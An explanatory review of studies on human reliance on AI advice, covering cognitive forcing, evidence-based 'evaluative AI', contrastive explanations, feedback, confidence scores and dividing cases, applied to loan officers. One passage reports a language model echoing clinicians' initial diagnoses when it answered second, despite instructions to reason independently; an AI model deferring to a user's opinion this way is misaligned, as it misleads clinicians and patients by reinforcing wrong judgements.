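Hospitals use checklists and short pauses before a diagnosis to interrupt quick, habitual judgements. Such a step is called a *cognitive forcing function*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the forcing conditions, people did one of three things:

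- They decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. The results for picking the ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
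| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy, apparently because people caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its good advice. A rough calculation from rounded averages suggests that when the AI was right, people were right about 72 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 67 per cent with forcing.

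People also rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they trusted these versions slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them, but neither difference was significant. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, over-reliance fell from 77 to 57 per cent, more than among others, but only this group trusted and liked the forcing versions significantly less.

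The three versions did not differ significantly in their results, so a bank could choose the one that takes the least time. An officer who handles 60 files a day would lose half an hour to 30-second waits, whereas pressing a button takes almost no time.

### Who should answer first

Experts who decide before seeing the advice may stick too firmly to their own answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who had already given an opinion were less likely to use an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

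The order can also influence the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians did slightly better when the language model gave its diagnosis first (85 per cent right) than when it gave a second opinion (82 per cent), but the trial was too small for that difference to mean much. The order had a much larger effect on how often the model repeated what the clinician had said.

According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the researchers later examined a sample of 58 cases. The model's answer fully matched the clinician's three initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it answered second and 3 per cent when it answered first. The model had been instructed to reason independently.

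An AI that repeats a clinician's opinion adds little, because the two together can outperform the better of them only if they make different mistakes. It may also make the clinician more confident in a wrong diagnosis. A simple remedy would be to show the model the clinician's answer only after both have answered separately. A loan model that scores a form avoids this problem because the loan officer's opinion is not part of its input.

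### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that cognitive forcing just delays the recommendation, and that the explanation still covers only the AI's own answer. He compares two friends who give advice. Bluster tells you what to do and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision support to work like Prudence, and calls this *evaluative AI*.

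In his example, a doctor examines a mark on a patient's skin. The software highlights three of seven diagnoses as plausible, without ranking them. The doctor selects one and reads that the mark's colour and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. She can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

Miller argues that experts usually begin with a hunch and that good ones test it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The trainees who formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A recommendation with an explanation does not help people test a hunch, because it contains only the case for the AI's answer.

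He admits that people might ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes more mental effort than reading a recommendation. He therefore proposes the method for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. A large business loan fits this description better than a credit card application.

Le and colleagues, a team that includes Miller, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The software calculated how strongly each fact about a house supported each price level:

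weight of evidence = log(probability of the fact at this price level / probability of the fact at the other levels)

Suppose 60 per cent of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm, the weight of evidence, is 1.39, so good construction is evidence for a high price. If 40 per cent of high-priced houses had some other feature, compared with 50 per cent of the rest, the weight would be −0.22, which is weak evidence against a high price.

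One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence, but not the recommendation it belonged to. The third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, with no recommendation:

| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
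| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The error score penalises people for being confident and wrong. People who saw evidence for every option scored significantly better than either of the other groups and took no longer. Hiding the recommendation was not enough by itself, because people who did not know which price the evidence supported rejected far too many correct answers.

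However, the researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. Showing people evidence for every option instead of a recommendation reduced their agreement with the model's wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and with its right answers by 6.6 points. If those effects stayed the same, the two methods would work equally well with a model that was right about 76 per cent of the time, and a recommendation would work better with a more accurate model. The drop in agreement with right answers might be smaller, though, if a more accurate model also produced clearer evidence.

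Evidence can also mislead people. In a follow-up, 95 people explained their choices. For one house, the evidence pointed clearly to a medium price and against a high one, but the actual price was high. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three price levels chose medium.

### Correcting a likely mistake

An AI can also compare its answer with the one that a person is likely to give. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built such a system for choosing exercises:

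1. One model picks the best of seven exercises for an imaginary person.
2. A second model, trained on laypeople's choices, predicts the wrong answer that people are most likely to give.
3. The software works out where the two exercises differ, for example in how much they improve flexibility.
4. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of the differences.

The system recommended pilates for a 62-year-old who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. Its explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would have listed everything in favour of pilates, including advantages it shares with resistance training.

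The 628 participants did five tasks alone, 14 with or without an AI, and then another five alone. The AI was right in about 71 per cent of cases. The last column below shows how well people did alone at the end, adjusted for how well they had started:

| | Right answers during the 14 tasks | Right answers alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with a likely mistake | 56% | 47% |
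| Comparison with the person's own answer, shown afterwards | 57% | 43% |

People learned significantly more from the comparison with a likely mistake than from an ordinary explanation, but it did not improve their decisions while they had the AI. Over-reliance stayed at 58 per cent, partly because of the experiment's design. When the AI's answer was wrong, the alternative it was compared with was even worse, so the comparison could not lead anyone to the right answer.

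People who first gave their own answer and then read why the AI's was better felt less competent and less free to choose. They also followed wrong advice as often as the other groups, although deciding first had helped in the experiment with meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that criticism of a person's own answer is especially persuasive.

This method is therefore useful mainly for training. A bank might use it so that officers can still judge applications if the model fails. However, the final test came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The method is also less useful when the only options are to approve or refuse, because the alternative is then obvious.

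### Sharing the situation

Designers can show people the circumstances in which an AI is making its recommendation instead of explaining its reasoning. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared the two approaches using data from 180 people. Each participant decided whether a space probe should land on Mars or abort. They studied charts of the planned descent and made a decision before seeing the AI's advice, which was right 60 per cent of the time and failed in certain weather.

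One group saw a one-sentence explanation with the advice. A second began with three screens about satellite positioning, the weather and the probe's angle of entry, and judged whether conditions were safe. A third had both kinds of help, and a fourth had neither. The three groups with help made the right final decision about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the group without it. Final agreement with the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

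People who saw only the explanation changed their answer to match the AI's slightly more often than those who also saw the context. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context reduces over-reliance. But this measure includes changes towards both right and wrong advice, and the two groups made about equally good decisions, so the extra changes did no clear harm.

The context was also unusually helpful, because it included the weather that caused the AI's errors. The data for the context group and the group without help came from earlier experiments, so other differences between the groups may have affected the comparison. Both kinds of help were more mentally demanding and took longer than no help. Still, context has a practical advantage for a bank that cannot inspect the workings of a model it has bought, because the bank can always show its officers the facts that go into the model.

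### Feedback and practice

People can learn when to trust an AI if they find out whether its advice was right. Berger and colleagues compared experiments that told participants the right answers with experiments that did not. The figures are standardised effect sizes for synergy:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Experiments with explanations | 0.30 | −0.31 |

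Feedback seemed to make a difference only when people also had explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. However, the figure of 0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. The direction of the result stayed the same when the researchers accounted for other features of the experiments, one at a time.

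Feedback also has to be quick and accurate, and a loan officer gets little such feedback in her daily work. A bank could instead let new officers practise on old loans with known outcomes, though these would come only from applicants it had approved.

Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*, tried similar preparation with 16 therapists who rated stroke patients' movements. The therapists could look through similar past cases and see how well the AI had done on them and how far human therapists had agreed. They then made more right decisions and fewer wrong ones than with feature attributions alone, but they also had more information, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. Such preparation takes time, but people do it before the work begins rather than at every decision.

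### Confidence scores and verbal explanations

A confidence score is quick to read and is meant to help people decide which advice to check. In the meal experiment, a message giving the AI's confidence, shown only when that confidence was low, made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone.

Confidence scores can be even less helpful when there are several AIs. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* had two AI teammates, built by different people. When asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent. When teams relied on confidence scores to choose an answer, they were right only 52.3 per cent of the time.

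Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the best kind of support depended on the task. In the first of three studies, 27 people had to find the missing part of a visual pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Confidence stayed level after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

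The second study gave 100 people similar puzzles, and the AI was right on six out of ten. People working alone solved 24.6 per cent. Groups with the AI solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, and the differences among these groups were not significant. The group that saw the AI's probability for each option solved the most. It also corrected 37.5 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2 per cent for the group that saw explanations from a language model, but this difference could have been due to chance.

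In the third study, 80 people answered verbal logic questions from US law school admission tests. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and was again right on six out of ten:

| What people saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and its probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
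| The answer and the language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations helped people both accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones, which is rare in this research. A likely reason is that readers can check an argument about a logic question against the text more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. But people still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

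The result needs repeating with more people, because each group had only 20. The paper also gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of them may be a mistake. People with these explanations beat the AI's 60 per cent accuracy, but the study cannot establish synergy because no group worked without the AI.

### Dividing the cases

A team can leave some questions to the AI instead of having people check every answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied this with 23 experienced quiz players and 16 AI agents based on older models such as GPT-4.1. In one part of the game, an AI teammate could answer without consulting anyone as soon as its confidence was high enough. If it was wrong, the whole team was shut out of the question and could lose points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game if they no longer trusted it.

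Muting the AI improved the results of eight of the nine teams, according to estimates of what would have happened if they hadn't muted it. These teams got 79 per cent of the benefit that perfect foresight would have given them. But they chose the best moment only 9 per cent of the time. In 73 per cent of cases they muted the AI too late, when it might already have lost them points.

In another part of the game, the team gave an answer and then saw its two AI teammates' answers. The players' own answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Always picking the better of the two AIs would have given 77.6 per cent, so the teams achieved synergy. With practice, teams also got better at picking the right AI when the two disagreed, from 27.1 per cent of the time early on to 75.0 per cent later.

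The results are impressive, but the question writers had deliberately written questions on which people and AIs would have different weaknesses. Teams were also easily reassured. When one AI agreed with their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

A computer can also divide the cases between the AI and a person. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers of the people who had seen probabilities in the visual puzzles. The rule used the AI's answer if the AI's first choice was much more probable than its second, and the person's answer otherwise. This raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent and would save people time, since they would need to see only the uncertain cases. The researchers applied the rule after the experiment and did not test it with new participants. The rule also depends on the AI being less sure when it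 is wrong, which was hardly true of GPT-5-mini in the experiment described earlier.

A bank could avoid that problem by dividing the work within each application instead. The model could check the figures on the form, while the officer finds out why the applicant missed payments. They would be answering different questions, so no one would have to judge when to trust one over the other, though someone would still have to combine the two answers into a decision.
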